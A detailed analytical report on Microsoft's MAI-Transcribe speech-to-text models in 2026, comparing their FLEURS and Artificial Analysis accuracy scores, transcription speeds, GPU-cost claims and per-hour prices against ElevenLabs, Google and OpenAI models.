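Microsoft chose the 25 languages by product usage, which makes sense because it planned to put the model in Copilot and Teams, although Suleyman's announcement gives no usage figures. A ranking by number of speakers would be different. Bengali and Urdu have far more speakers than Danish, Finnish or Norwegian, but only the three Nordic languages are among the 25.

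The 25 languages in the average are also the only ones MAI-Transcribe-1 supports. Its developers could concentrate on them, whereas OpenAI launched Whisper with 99 languages, as The AI Economy pointed out. This doesn't matter to a customer who needs only those 25. For anyone else, the average leaves out Whisper's main advantage, its ability to transcribe dozens of languages that MAI-Transcribe-1 could not.

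Microsoft chose the languages by usage but weighted them equally in the average. Norwegian counts as much as English, so the 3.8% isn't the error rate a typical user of Microsoft's products would see, even on speech as clear as that in FLEURS.

### FLEURS scores of the later versions

Microsoft has published a FLEURS average for each of the three batch models that followed, over a longer list of languages each time:

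| Model | Average over the top 25 languages | Average over all languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April 2026) | 3.8% or 3.9% | Same 25 languages |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | 3.7%, probably | 4.86% over 43 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | 3.4% | 5.2% over 60 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 (December) | Not stated | 4.5% over 64 |

Judged by the right-hand column alone, the model seems to get worse until September. In the middle column it improves, but that reading depends on two assumptions. Microsoft did not say how many languages the 3.7% for version 1.5 covers, but compared it with version 1's 3.9%, so it probably covers the original 25. On the product page for version 2, Microsoft AI describes the 3.4% as an average over the "Top 25 Languages" without listing them. If the 25 languages are the same throughout, the error rate fell by 10% to 13% between version 1 and version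 2.

The overall average rose because Microsoft added harder languages. Version 1.5's 43 error rates must add up to 43 × 4.86, or about 209 points. The original 25 account for 25 × 3.7, or 92.5 points, which leaves an average of about 6.5% for the 18 new languages. The same calculation for version 2 also gives about 6.5% for the 35 languages outside the top 25.

Testing more languages can change rivals' error rates even more than Microsoft's, and so change the size of its lead. For version 1.5, Microsoft AI reported average error rates over 43 languages of 5.53% for Scribe v2, 5.63% for the Gemini model and 5.73% for OpenAI's. Microsoft's model was ahead by 0.67 to 0.87 percentage points, or 12% to 15% fewer errors. On the 60 languages used for version 2, 杨 reported 10.4% for GPT-Transcribe and 22.8% for Whisper-large-v3, even when the tester specified the language.

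By September, "GPT-Transcribe" presumably meant OpenAI's new model, which The Decoder had reported as more accurate than GPT-4o Transcribe on a test in English. Yet its average error rate on the longer list of 60 languages was 10.4%, almost twice the 5.73% of the OpenAI model in Microsoft's June comparison. The most likely reason is the 17 languages that Microsoft had added since June, which include Armenian, Icelandic, Kazakh and Swahili. If the new model had also averaged 5.73% on the original 43 languages, an average of about 22% on the other 17 would bring its overall average to 10.4%. The difference between the June and September averages would therefore be of almost no use to a customer who needs only English and Spanish.

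Versions are best compared on the same languages. IT之家's *全球最佳转录AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on version 2.5, says the new model's error rate was 23% lower than its predecessor's on the 60 languages that both support. If that refers to FLEURS, the average over those languages fell from 5.2% to about 4.0%. The published average over 64 languages is 4.5%, which implies an error rate between 10% and 14% in the four added languages. Those four would then have raised the average by about half a point, which is as large as the difference between version 1's and version 2's scores on the top 25 languages.

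## What independent English tests found

On launch day, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gave MAI-Transcribe-1 a word error rate of 3.0% in English, or about 30 errors per 1,000 words. The model ranked fourth, behind ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 (2.3%), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at its "High" setting (2.9%) and Mistral's Voxtral Small (2.9%).

No other outside organization appears to have published an accuracy score for version 1, so the independent evidence covers only English, one of the model's 25 languages.

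### The recordings in the test

Artificial Analysis calls its measure AA-WER. It is a weighted average over about eight hours of English speech from three sources, which Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes as follows:

| Source | Type of speech | Recordings | Total length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Requests to voice agents and similar speech | 469, of 8 to 109 seconds | About 250 minutes | 50% |
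| VoxPopuli | Proceedings of the European Parliament | 628, of 5 to 38 seconds | About 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors about their results | 6, of about 14 to 22 minutes | About 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis made the first set itself and introduced it in February 2026. According to *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), participants from 17 accent groups recorded themselves reading scripted prompts on their own laptops, phones and other devices. The largest share of the prompts, 40%, imitates calls to customer service and other voice agents. Others imitate instructions to a coding assistant or business meetings, or use the jargon of fields such as insurance and healthcare. In one sample, a caller gets a letter wrong while giving an account number, then corrects it.

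Most participants spoke naturally, but in a quarter of the recordings they were assigned a style, such as fast, quiet or slightly out of breath. About 30% of the recordings have background noise. The company reviewed about 1,300 recordings and kept 469.

AgentTalk makes up half of the score. It is private, so developers can't train on it, as they could with the FLEURS test recordings. The other half comes from public parliamentary and earnings recordings, which a model may have been trained on.

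### Corrected reference transcripts

Artificial Analysis also checked the reference transcripts of the two public sets by hand and found many mistakes. One parliamentary transcript left out "Thank you" at the start of a speech, and another had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries".

The corrections lowered the average model's error rate by 3.5 percentage points on the parliamentary recordings and by 5.6 on the earnings calls. Each set counts for a quarter of the total, so the old references would have added about 2.3 points to a typical model's AA-WER, as much as Scribe v2's entire score. The effect varied by model. On the parliamentary set, Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell by 5.1 points, while that of Google's Chirp 2 rose by 1.4. Artificial Analysis dropped a third public set, of recorded meetings, because fixing its transcripts would have required too many judgment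 calls.

The corrected references are verbatim. If a speaker said "the the", the reference keeps both words, and a model that writes only one has made one deletion error. Filler words such as "um" don't affect the score, because the scoring program removes them from both the reference and the model's transcript.

### How the recordings become one score

Artificial Analysis sends the audio to the same programming interface that customers use, so a score applies to a model as hosted by a particular company, and scores for the same model can differ greatly between hosts. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Whisper-large-v3 at 4.1% on one hosting service, 4.5% on another and 10.1% on a third. If a model accepts written instructions, the testers ask it to transcribe the audio verbatim. They submit each earnings call whole if the model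 can handle the length. Otherwise, they cut it into chunks of about nine minutes, or 30 seconds if necessary.

The scoring program then normalizes both texts with OpenAI's Whisper rules for English and a long list of additions. For example, it treats "7:00pm" and "7pm" as equal but keeps the dollar sign in "$50", because removing it would change the meaning.

Within each source, the program weights error rates by recording length, so a short clip full of errors has little effect on the average. Microsoft's FLEURS average for version 2.5 instead gives every recording the same weight.

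The last step combines the three sources:

AA-WER = 0.50 × AgentTalk + 0.25 × VoxPopuli + 0.25 × Earnings22

Artificial Analysis gave no component scores for version 1 in the text of its launch-day report. The first two rows below are invented examples of how different models could both reach 3.0%. The other two rows use scores that Artificial Analysis published for Scribe v2 in February and MAI-Transcribe-1.5 in June.

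| Model | AgentTalk | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 | AA-WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 2.6% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Invented model B | 2.2% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Scribe v2 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Although their totals are identical, model B would be the better choice for a voice assistant and model A for long business calls. Without the components, a buyer can't tell whether version 1 resembled A or B.

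### How firm fourth place was

The gap between version 1 and the two models just above it was 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to show much about which is more accurate. Assuming 150 words a minute, the test has roughly 73,000 words. By the same rough calculation as for FLEURS, the difference between two scores near 3.0% has a standard error of about 0.09 points, and probably more.

A single recording could also account for the gap. Each of the six earnings calls makes up about 4% of the total score, so an error rate 2.4 points higher on one call would add 0.1 points. Rounding can also create a 0.1-point gap, since 2.96% and 2.94% would appear as 3.0% and 2.9%. Version 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small were effectively tied. Scribe v2's lead of 0.7 points is much harder to explain by chance.

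### Why the model came first on FLEURS and fourth here

The two rankings differ mainly because they included different models. The three models that beat version 1 in the independent English ranking were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Voxtral Small and Scribe v2. Of these, Microsoft included only Scribe v2 in its April comparison on FLEURS.

Version 1, at 3.0%, would have come second in English among the five models that Microsoft compared. On the November leaderboard, Scribe v2 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (on its "Minimal" setting) 3.4%, GPT-4o Transcribe (probably the "GPT-Transcribe" of Microsoft's April test) 4.0%, and Whisper-large-v3 4.1% or worse. These scores are more recent than version 1's, but Artificial Analysis made its scoring more lenient in between, so the three weaker models probably did no better in April.

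Scribe v2's lead in English is compatible with Microsoft's result, because Scribe v2 matched or beat MAI-Transcribe-1 in 10 of the 25 languages on FLEURS, and English may have been one of them.

The speech differs too, though less than the source names suggest. Half of AA-WER comes from people reading prepared text, as in FLEURS. But the FLEURS sentences are from Wikipedia, while those in AgentTalk have more of the account numbers, brand names and technical terms that businesses need to get right. The earnings calls are harder still because they have specialist vocabulary and people talking over each other. In February, the lowest error rate on them was 4.1%, compared with 1.7% on the parliamentary speeches.

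Version 1 may also have lost points on AA-WER for removing some repeated words. Microsoft added the choice between tidied and verbatim transcripts only after that version. Removing repeated words would rarely matter on FLEURS, because its references are the sentences that the speakers were supposed to read.

### The lower score in Microsoft's June comparison

When Microsoft launched version 1.5 in June, it published an image of a table comparing the new model with version 1. Microsoft AI's alt text for the image lists "overall WER (2.6% vs 2.4%)". The second number is version 1.5's AA-WER, so the first is probably version 1's score on the same index. But Artificial Analysis had put version 1 at 3.0% two months earlier.

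A change in the scoring rules is the most obvious possible explanation. Artificial Analysis revised its normalization in April and again in May to accept more ways of writing the same thing. Before the April revision, for example, a model that wrote "15-20 minutes" for "fifteen to twenty minutes" could be penalized for the missing "to". The May revision covered negative percentages, decimals and abbreviated units. Version 1 produces formatted text, so these changes could have improved its score.

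Other models improved less, however. The three that were ahead of version 1 in April each had an error rate only 0.1 points lower in November, whereas version 1's would have dropped by 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell by 0.2 points from February to November, from 3.1% to 2.9%. Rescoring alone could have lowered version 1's error rate by 0.4 points only if the old rules had penalized its formatting unusually heavily.

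There are at least two other explanations. Microsoft could have improved the model after launch, since it reserves the right to change preview models, or the alternative text could be wrong. That text gives 53 seconds as the time both versions need to transcribe an hour of audio, but the post itself gives less than 15 seconds for version 1.5. Neither company has published an explanation, and version 1 was missing from the leaderboard by late October, so its current score can't be checked there.

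Version 1.5 made 20% fewer errors than version 1 if version 1's error rate was 3.0%, but only 8% fewer if it was 2.6%. Microsoft used the 2.6% figure, which makes its new model look less impressive, and that is a reason to take that figure seriously.

### How the later versions scored

Microsoft's next two batch models moved up the ranking:

| Model | AA-WER at launch | Rank at launch | Rank in late November |
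|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | 3.0% | 4th | Not listed |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | 2.4% | 3rd | 10th |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | 2.0% | 2nd | Joint 3rd |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 (December) | Not stated by Microsoft | Not stated by Microsoft | Not yet released |

In June, only Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (1.7%) and Scribe v2 (2.2%) were ahead of version 1.5. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) ranks it second on the parliamentary speeches, fourth on the earnings calls and fifth on AgentTalk, the private set, which carries the most weight. The lower rank on AgentTalk could mean that the public recordings overstate some models' accuracy, but a difference of a few places is weak evidence for that.

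Microsoft's pages give slightly different scores for version 1.5. Microsoft AI's model card lists 2.38%, which matches the published 2.4%, while another Microsoft page lists 2.5%. In the model card, Microsoft AI also attributes part of the improvement over version 1 to "better noise robustness". AA-WER has no separate score for noisy audio, so it can't confirm this. The AgentTalk recordings with background noise make up only about 15% of the total.

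Version 2 reached an error rate of 2.0% in September. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* (2026) reported that only Alibaba's model was more accurate at that point. Scribe v2 was at 2.2%, Google's new Gemini 3.5 Transcribe at 2.6% and OpenAI's new GPT-Transcribe at 3.3%. Version 2 made a third fewer errors in English than version 1 did at launch, though the revised scoring may account for some of the difference.

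Version 2 was still second on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in late October. By late November, ElevenLabs had overtaken it with Scribe v3, at 1.9%, and a preview model from China Telecom had tied it at 2.0%. Version 1.5 fell from third to tenth between June and November, though its score didn't change. Even at 2.6%, version 1 would have tied for 13th in November, less than eight months after it ranked fourth.

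Artificial Analysis ranks streaming models on a separate list. It plays them the same recordings in real time, so MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming's first place on that list in October isn't comparable with these results.

Microsoft announced version 2.5 on December 3 without giving an AA-WER score or rank, but it said the model is more accurate on Artificial Analysis than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and Scribe v3. If so, its score should be no higher than Scribe v3's 1.9%. Version 2.5 is most likely second, behind Alibaba's model, because Microsoft advertised first places on two multilingual rankings in the same announcement and would probably have advertised a first place on AA-WER too.

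## How fast the model transcribes recordings

Artificial Analysis measured MAI-Transcribe-1 at about 69 times real time in April 2026, so an hour of audio took about 52 seconds to transcribe. Microsoft published only a speed comparison with its own older service, Azure Fast, and gave no test conditions.

### From sound to text

VentureBeat and The AI Economy reported at launch that the model combines a bidirectional audio encoder with a transformer text decoder. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Microsoft AI doesn't describe the architecture in the model card or the launch post, so the steps below show how models of this type generally work, using a ten-minute phone call as an example. Microsoft's model may differ in detail.

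1. **Sound to features.** A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 per second. A program takes a snapshot every 10 milliseconds of how much energy the sound has at each pitch. The call becomes 60,000 snapshots.
2. **Encoding.** The encoder merges neighbouring snapshots, often in pairs, which leaves 30,000 positions. It then works out a list of numbers for each position that represents the speech there. "Bidirectional" means that it uses the audio both before and after that position.
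3. **Decoding.** The decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. To choose each one, the decoder uses the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. At 150 words a minute, the call has 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens.

The encoder can process all its positions at the same time, which suits GPUs. The decoder has to generate tokens one at a time, so decoding usually takes most of the time on long recordings.

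Results from other models are consistent with this. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares more than 60 speech recognition systems, reports that those with a large language model as the decoder had the lowest average error rates in English but were much slower than those with either of two simpler kinds of decoder, CTC and TDT. A CTC decoder predicts the text for every position at once, and a TDT decoder skips over stretches of audio. In late November 2026, the fastest model on Artificial Analysis' list was a TDT model from NVIDIA, at 628 times real time. Its English error rate was 4.5%, compared with 3.0% for MAI-Transcribe-1 at launch.

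Long recordings also require more computation in the encoder. In a standard transformer, the encoder compares every position with every other, so 30,000 positions require 900 million comparisons in each layer. Whisper avoids this by working on 30-second segments of 1,500 positions each, which reduces the total for the call's 20 segments to 45 million comparisons per layer. A service can also transcribe the segments in parallel, so that each decoder writes about 100 tokens instead of one decoder writing 2,000 in a row. But the model loses some context wherever one segment ends and the next begins. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how version 1 divides long files.

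### Why the design suits finished recordings

A bidirectional encoder needs the audio that comes after each word, which doesn't exist yet in live speech. A developer could resend all the audio so far every second, but the encoder would have to start from the beginning each time. Over one minute, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 seconds of audio instead of 60.

In streaming models, the encoder usually uses only past audio, sometimes with a fraction of a second of what follows. This lets the models reuse earlier computations as more audio arrives, but gives them less context for each word.

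### What Azure Fast is

Microsoft's April posts don't define "Azure Fast", but it is almost certainly the fast transcription service in Azure Speech. In the model card for version 2, Microsoft AI calls the API for that model the "Azure Speech Fast API".

Microsoft's *Azure Speech Speech to text* lists three services: real-time transcription for live audio, fast transcription for recorded files that customers need back quickly, and batch transcription for large volumes of recordings. According to Microsoft's *Get started with speech on Azure*, a batch job normally starts within minutes, but the company doesn't estimate exactly when. With fast transcription, the customer's program sends a file and waits for the transcript to come back in the response.

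Microsoft's *Use the fast transcription API with Azure Speech in Foundry Tools* describes an API that returns results faster than real time with "predictable latency" and accepts files of up to five hours and 500 MB. It also lists MAI-Transcribe as an option in the same API. Developers call the old and new models at the same web address and choose between them with a setting. "Batch transcription speed" in Microsoft's claim therefore refers to finished recordings in general, not to the separate Azure service called batch transcription.

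Microsoft gave figures for fast transcription when it introduced the service in 2024:

- *Announcing new multi-modal capabilities with Azure AI Speech* (ronakchokshi, 2024), a company blog post from May, put the speed at up to 40 times real time, or ten minutes of audio in 15 seconds.
- *Fast Transcription Public Preview in Azure AI Speech* (ArcherZ, 2024), from July, put the typical time for a 20-minute file at under a minute, which is more than 20 times real time.

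### What the 2.5-times claim leaves out

Microsoft AI wrote that the new model was "2.5x faster" than Azure Fast, which could strictly mean 3.5 times the speed. Suleyman put the speed at "2.5x that of" the older service, so a file that took Azure Fast 100 seconds should take MAI-Transcribe-1 about 40. Neither post describes the test, and several conditions could change the result:

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
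|---|---|
| Length of the files | Fixed delays make up more of the total on short files |
| Language setting | Microsoft advises customers to name the language to reduce delay on Azure Fast |
| Hardware | More or newer GPUs can make either service faster |
| Region | Microsoft warned in 2024 that Azure Fast could be slower in some regions |
| Load | Requests may have to queue when the service is busy |
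| Meaning of "speed" | It could be the wait for one file or the total amount of audio processed |

File length alone can make most of the advantage disappear. Suppose two services each need one second to receive a file and return the text. After that, the new one transcribes at 100 times real time and the old one at 40 times, exactly 2.5 times slower:

| Recording | New service | Old service | Advantage |
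|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.25 seconds | 1.1 times |
| 5 minutes | 4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 2.1 times |
| 1 hour | 37 seconds | 91 seconds | 2.5 times |

A company with an archive of long interviews would get nearly the full benefit, while someone dictating a text message would hardly notice.

The last row of the first table matters most to large customers. Response time is how long one customer waits for one transcript, while throughput is how much audio the whole service can process in a given time. If a service has ten workers that each transcribe a five-minute file in five seconds, a customer who sends one file waits five seconds. A customer who sends 100 files waits 50 seconds for the last one, because the service can process only ten at a time. With 20 workers, the 100 files would take 25 seconds, but a single file would still take five.

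Azure Fast has this kind of queue. In *Fast Transcription API not achieving expected concurrent processing throughput on Standard Tier* (Su, 2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer sent it increasing numbers of five-minute files at once. The documented limit was 100 simultaneous requests, but throughput didn't rise as the customer expected. A support moderator from Microsoft's external staff explained that the service accepts 100 requests but processes far fewer at a time for each customer while the rest wait. The moderator said fast transcription is optimized for single jobs with low delay and recommended Azure's batch service for high throughput.

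Microsoft probably meant response time, since the service it chose as the baseline is designed to respond quickly. If it meant throughput, a customer with one file might not get a transcript any sooner. Either way, the baseline is Microsoft's own product, so the claim doesn't show whether MAI-Transcribe-1 was faster than models from ElevenLabs, Google or OpenAI.

### What Artificial Analysis measured

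Artificial Analysis calls its measure the speed factor. Its formula is:

Speed factor = length of the audio ÷ time the service takes to return the transcript

On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave MAI-Transcribe-1 a speed factor of about 69, meaning it transcribed about 69 seconds of audio per second. At that rate, an hour of audio would take about 52 seconds. A ten-minute call would take just under nine seconds, if the speed factor were the same at both lengths.

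The testers use the public interface and include network delay, so the result is close to what a customer would experience. They measure repeatedly at random times and report the median, which limits the effect of one unusually slow request. They don't state the length of the test files, so the figure may not hold for very short or very long recordings.

MAI-Transcribe-1 was the fastest of the five most accurate models on the English ranking at the time. No other evidence from April compares its speed with that of rivals. Less accurate models can be much faster, as NVIDIA's was in November.

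The result is also compatible with Microsoft's claim. If 69 times real time was 2.5 times the speed of Azure Fast, then Azure Fast ran at about 28 times real time, which is between the two figures in Microsoft's 2024 posts. This is only a rough check, because Microsoft may have changed Azure Fast in the two years after those posts and may have tested different files.

Speed varies between hosts even more than accuracy does. In late November, Artificial Analysis listed Whisper-large-v3 at 2.7 times real time on one company's servers, 117 on another's and 289 on a third's. Microsoft hosted MAI-Transcribe-1 itself, so its speed of 69 times real time depended on both the model's design and the hardware Microsoft assigned to the preview.

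### Live captions and voice agents

Microsoft promoted the model for live use, although the model card rules out real-time transcription. In the launch post, Microsoft AI suggested it for closed captions and dictation and called it the "foundational layer" of a voice agent. Moneypenny also suggested it for automated phone menus and live help for call-center staff. In June, Microsoft AI still described its approach as "batch-first" and listed a streaming interface as future work.

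Voice agents are the easier case because they normally wait for the user to finish a request before replying. A program can detect the pause and send the whole request as one short recording, which gives the model all the context it needs. Microsoft supports this use in Voice Live, its interface for spoken conversations with AI, where developers can select MAI-Transcribe for the user's speech. The user still has to wait while the model transcribes the entire request, whereas a streaming model would have transcribed most of it before the pause.

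Captions are harder because they have to appear while the person is still talking. If the developer sends the audio in chunks, as the model card advises, and every reply takes half a second, the delays are:

| Chunk length | Delay for the first word in a chunk | Delay for the last word | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1,800 |
| 10 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 360 |
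| 30 seconds | 30.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 120 |

A faster model would barely reduce the delay. If the reply took 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5, the longest delay with ten-second chunks would fall only from 10.5 to 10.1 seconds. Shorter chunks reduce the delay more, but they create more places where accuracy can suffer.

A cut can fall in the middle of a word, leaving too little of it in either chunk to recognize. A cut between words also removes context. If one chunk ends with "the patient was given fifteen" and the next begins with "milligrams", the model has to distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" without the rest of the sentence. It may also end the first chunk with a full stop and start the next with a capital letter. If the developer hasn't specified a language, the model has to identify it again from each short chunk.

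Developers can reduce these errors by cutting at pauses, though a fast speaker may go a long time without pausing. They can also overlap the chunks and merge the duplicated words. With ten-second chunks that overlap by two seconds, a new chunk starts every eight seconds, so the model processes 25% more audio.

The model card has no figure for the accuracy lost to chunking. The nearest comparison is between two later models. Microsoft AI's product page lists English error rates from Artificial Analysis of 2.0% for MAI-Transcribe-2 and 2.5% for its streaming version. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses the same recordings for both, and the streaming version made about 25% more errors. But the streaming version is a separate model made for live speech, so the loss from chunking with MAI-Transcribe-1 could be larger or smaller.

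Microsoft reports a delay of about 128 milliseconds for the streaming model. This includes only the model's computation, so a user would also wait for the network. The 128 milliseconds is still far shorter than the delay for the first word of a ten-second chunk.

### Speeds of the later versions

Microsoft's later batch models were much faster. In the table, the times in brackets are for one hour of audio, calculated from the speed factor:

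| Model | Artificial Analysis, at launch | Artificial Analysis, late November | Microsoft's own time for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | About 69 (52 seconds) | Not listed | Probably 53 seconds |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | About 276 (13 seconds) | 79.6 (45 seconds) | Under 15 seconds |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 410.7 (9 seconds) | 341.6 (11 seconds) | About 10 seconds |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | Not stated by Microsoft | Not yet released | Under 6 seconds |

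The 53-second figure comes from the unreliable image description in Microsoft's June post. It is almost identical to the outside test's 52 seconds, so it is probably correct for version 1.

Version 1.5 was four times as fast as version 1 in Artificial Analysis' launch-day tests, and more than twice as fast as any other model in the top ten for accuracy. Microsoft AI attributed the improvement to "how the model handles long audios" but gave no details. The new version may transcribe more segments at the same time. An hour of speech has about 12,000 tokens, so a single decoder would have to write 800 tokens a second to transcribe it in 15 seconds.

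By late November, version 1.5 had lost most of that speed. It ran at 79.6 times real time, only 15% faster than version 1 at launch. Microsoft may have moved GPUs to newer models, since version 2 slowed by only 17% between September and November. An entry named "Azure Speech 09-2026" ran at 148.8 times real time. If that is the successor to Azure Fast, Microsoft's older product line had overtaken version 1.5.

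Comparisons with rivals also go out of date quickly. eWeek reported that version 2 ran at 410.7 times real time at launch, which Microsoft AI said was about ten times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe. That puts the OpenAI model at about 41 times real time. In November it ran at 63.6 times real time, and version 2 was only 5.4 times as fast. This explains why Microsoft's December announcement described version 2.5 as twice as fast as version 2 but only "nearly 9x faster" than GPT-Transcribe.

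Microsoft based those December comparisons on Artificial Analysis' speed factors. The time of under six seconds per hour of audio, or more than 600 times real time, is the company's internal measurement. At that speed, sending the file can take longer than transcribing it. An hour of uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second is about 115 MB, which takes at least nine seconds to upload over a 100-megabit connection. Converting the file to MP3 could reduce that to two or three seconds.

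## GPU cost and the price to customers

In April 2026, Microsoft claimed that MAI-Transcribe-1 cost about half as much in GPU spending as competing models, but it did not name the competitors, hardware or test method. Customers paid $0.36 per hour of audio, the same price as for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and, apparently, Microsoft's older service.

### The versions of the GPU claim

Moneypenny said the model's GPU cost was "approximately 50% lower" than that of "leading alternatives". Suleyman told VentureBeat that Microsoft could deliver the model with half the GPUs of "the state-of-the-art competition". *Microsoft's New In-House AI Models (MAI-Transcribe, MAI-Voice, MAI-Image)* (kumar_rahul, 2026), an April 26 post on a Microsoft blog for app developers, compared the GPU cost only with "prior Azure speech offerings" and gave no percentage.

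Using half as many GPUs halves the cost only if both models run on equally expensive GPUs. A model can also be cheaper to run than Microsoft's older services and still cost more than a rival.

Moneypenny repeated the claim later in the same post as "nearly half the GPU cost", with a footnote that gives only the model's FLEURS ranking, which measures accuracy. Microsoft AI's model card and launch post have no GPU figure. An undated Microsoft page about the model attributes the saving to its architecture and training data but gives no measurements.

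### How to calculate GPU cost

The GPU cost of transcribing one hour of audio is:

GPU cost per audio hour = (hourly price of one GPU × number of GPUs) ÷ hours of audio transcribed per clock hour

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and is always busy. The table compares four invented ways of using it:

| Setup | GPUs | Audio hours per clock hour | GPU cost per audio hour | Wait for a one-hour file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
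| Original model, one file at a time | 1 | 50 | 4 cents | 72 seconds |
| Model with twice the throughput | 1 | 100 | 2 cents | 36 seconds |
| Original model, each file split between two GPUs | 2 | 100 | 4 cents | 36 seconds |
| Original model, four files at once, each at half speed | 1 | 100 | 2 cents | 144 seconds |

Doubling the throughput of one GPU halves the cost, but adding a second GPU to finish each file sooner doesn't, because the operator then pays for two GPUs. In the last row, the cost halves even though each customer waits twice as long.

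The 2.5-times speed claim therefore neither proves nor contradicts the cost claim. If MAI-Transcribe-1 and Azure Fast each processed one file at a time on the same hardware, running 2.5 times as fast would cut the GPU cost per file by 60%. But if Microsoft gave the new model 2.5 times as many GPUs per file, the cost might not change.

The cost also depends on the price of GPUs. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, once cut the prices of some machines with NVIDIA GPUs by up to 45%. At the full discount, the 4 cents in the first row would become 2.2 cents with no change to the model. A comparison between models has to use the same GPU price for both, or a difference in cost may come from the price of the hardware.

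Idle time has a similar effect. If customers send only enough audio to keep a GPU busy half the time, each hour of audio costs twice as much to process.

### How Microsoft could know its rivals' costs

Microsoft could measure the GPU cost of some rival models, but probably not all. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so anyone can run that model and count the GPUs it uses. Microsoft also sells GPT-4o Transcribe through Azure, according to the price comparison site CloudPrice. Microsoft's catalog entry for the successor, GPT-Transcribe, describes models sold this way as "managed by Microsoft". If Microsoft ran GPT-4o Transcribe on the same terms, it would have had direct access to the model's GPU usage data.

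The computing costs of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and Google's Gemini are harder to determine. An outsider can time their responses but can't tell from the time alone how many processors worked on a file or how many other files those processors handled at once. Microsoft would have had to estimate the costs or get them from the companies.

The "leading alternatives" were therefore most likely OpenAI's models, though Microsoft hasn't confirmed this. If so, the claim is much narrower than it sounds, because both models were older than MAI-Transcribe-1 and less accurate in English.

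Other companies publish more about running costs. AWS News' *Cost-effective multilingual audio transcription at scale with Parakeet-TDT and AWS Batch* (2026), a summary of a post on Amazon's machine learning blog, reports that NVIDIA's Parakeet model transcribes a minute of audio in 0.24 seconds on a rented g6.xlarge machine. At that speed, one machine transcribes 250 hours of audio in an hour. The summary puts the cost at fractions of a cent per hour of audio, which readers can check using the machine's rental price. Readers can't check Microsoft's claim this way because none of the inputs are public.

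### The price in April 2026

The launch price was $0.36 per hour of audio, or $6 per 1,000 minutes, the unit Artificial Analysis uses to list prices. A call center would have paid $3,600 a month to transcribe 10,000 hours of recordings.

OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, one of the four rivals Microsoft compared with its model on accuracy, cost the same as Microsoft's model. On March 30, three days before Microsoft's launch, the price tracker *सार्वजनिक LLM API मूल्य* (Hindi for "public LLM API prices") recorded OpenAI's own estimate of $0.006 a minute for GPT-4o Transcribe. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* supports this figure, since it lists the next model at $0.0045 a minute after a 25% cut, which implies an earlier price of $0.006.

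The prices below for the other three rivals are from Artificial Analysis' late-November list, so they may differ from April prices. The error rates are for English and also date from November, except for MAI-Transcribe-1's.

| Service | Price per hour of audio | Date of price | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | $0.36 | April | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | $0.36 | March | 4.0% |
| Scribe v2 | $0.22 | November | 2.2% |
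| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.07 | November | 3.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3, three hosts | $0.07 to $0.25 | November | 4.1% to 10.1% |

Unless ElevenLabs cut its price sharply after April, Scribe v2 was both cheaper than Microsoft's model and more accurate in English.

### Whether it had the best price-performance of any large cloud

Microsoft AI advertised "the best price-to-performance of any large cloud provider". That wording excludes ElevenLabs from the comparison and leaves Amazon and Google as the main competitors. Suleyman went further in the VentureBeat interview, saying Microsoft's new models would be the cheapest from any of the largest cloud companies.

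Microsoft's claim holds up well against Google's dedicated transcription service. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* listed a standard rate of $0.016 a minute in August, or $0.96 an hour, which is 2.7 times Microsoft's price. Google's rate falls with volume, to $0.004 for each minute beyond two million a month, but a customer would need about 6.5 million minutes a month before Google's total bill fell below Microsoft's, ignoring any volume discount from Microsoft. Google also charges for each audio channel, so a call with the agent and the customer on separate channels costs $1.92 an hour. The service's Chirp 3 model had an English error rate of 4.3% in November.

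Google has a cheaper option called dynamic batch, which costs $0.003 a minute, or $0.18 an hour. That is half Microsoft's price, but Google intends it for customers who can wait up to 24 hours for a transcript.

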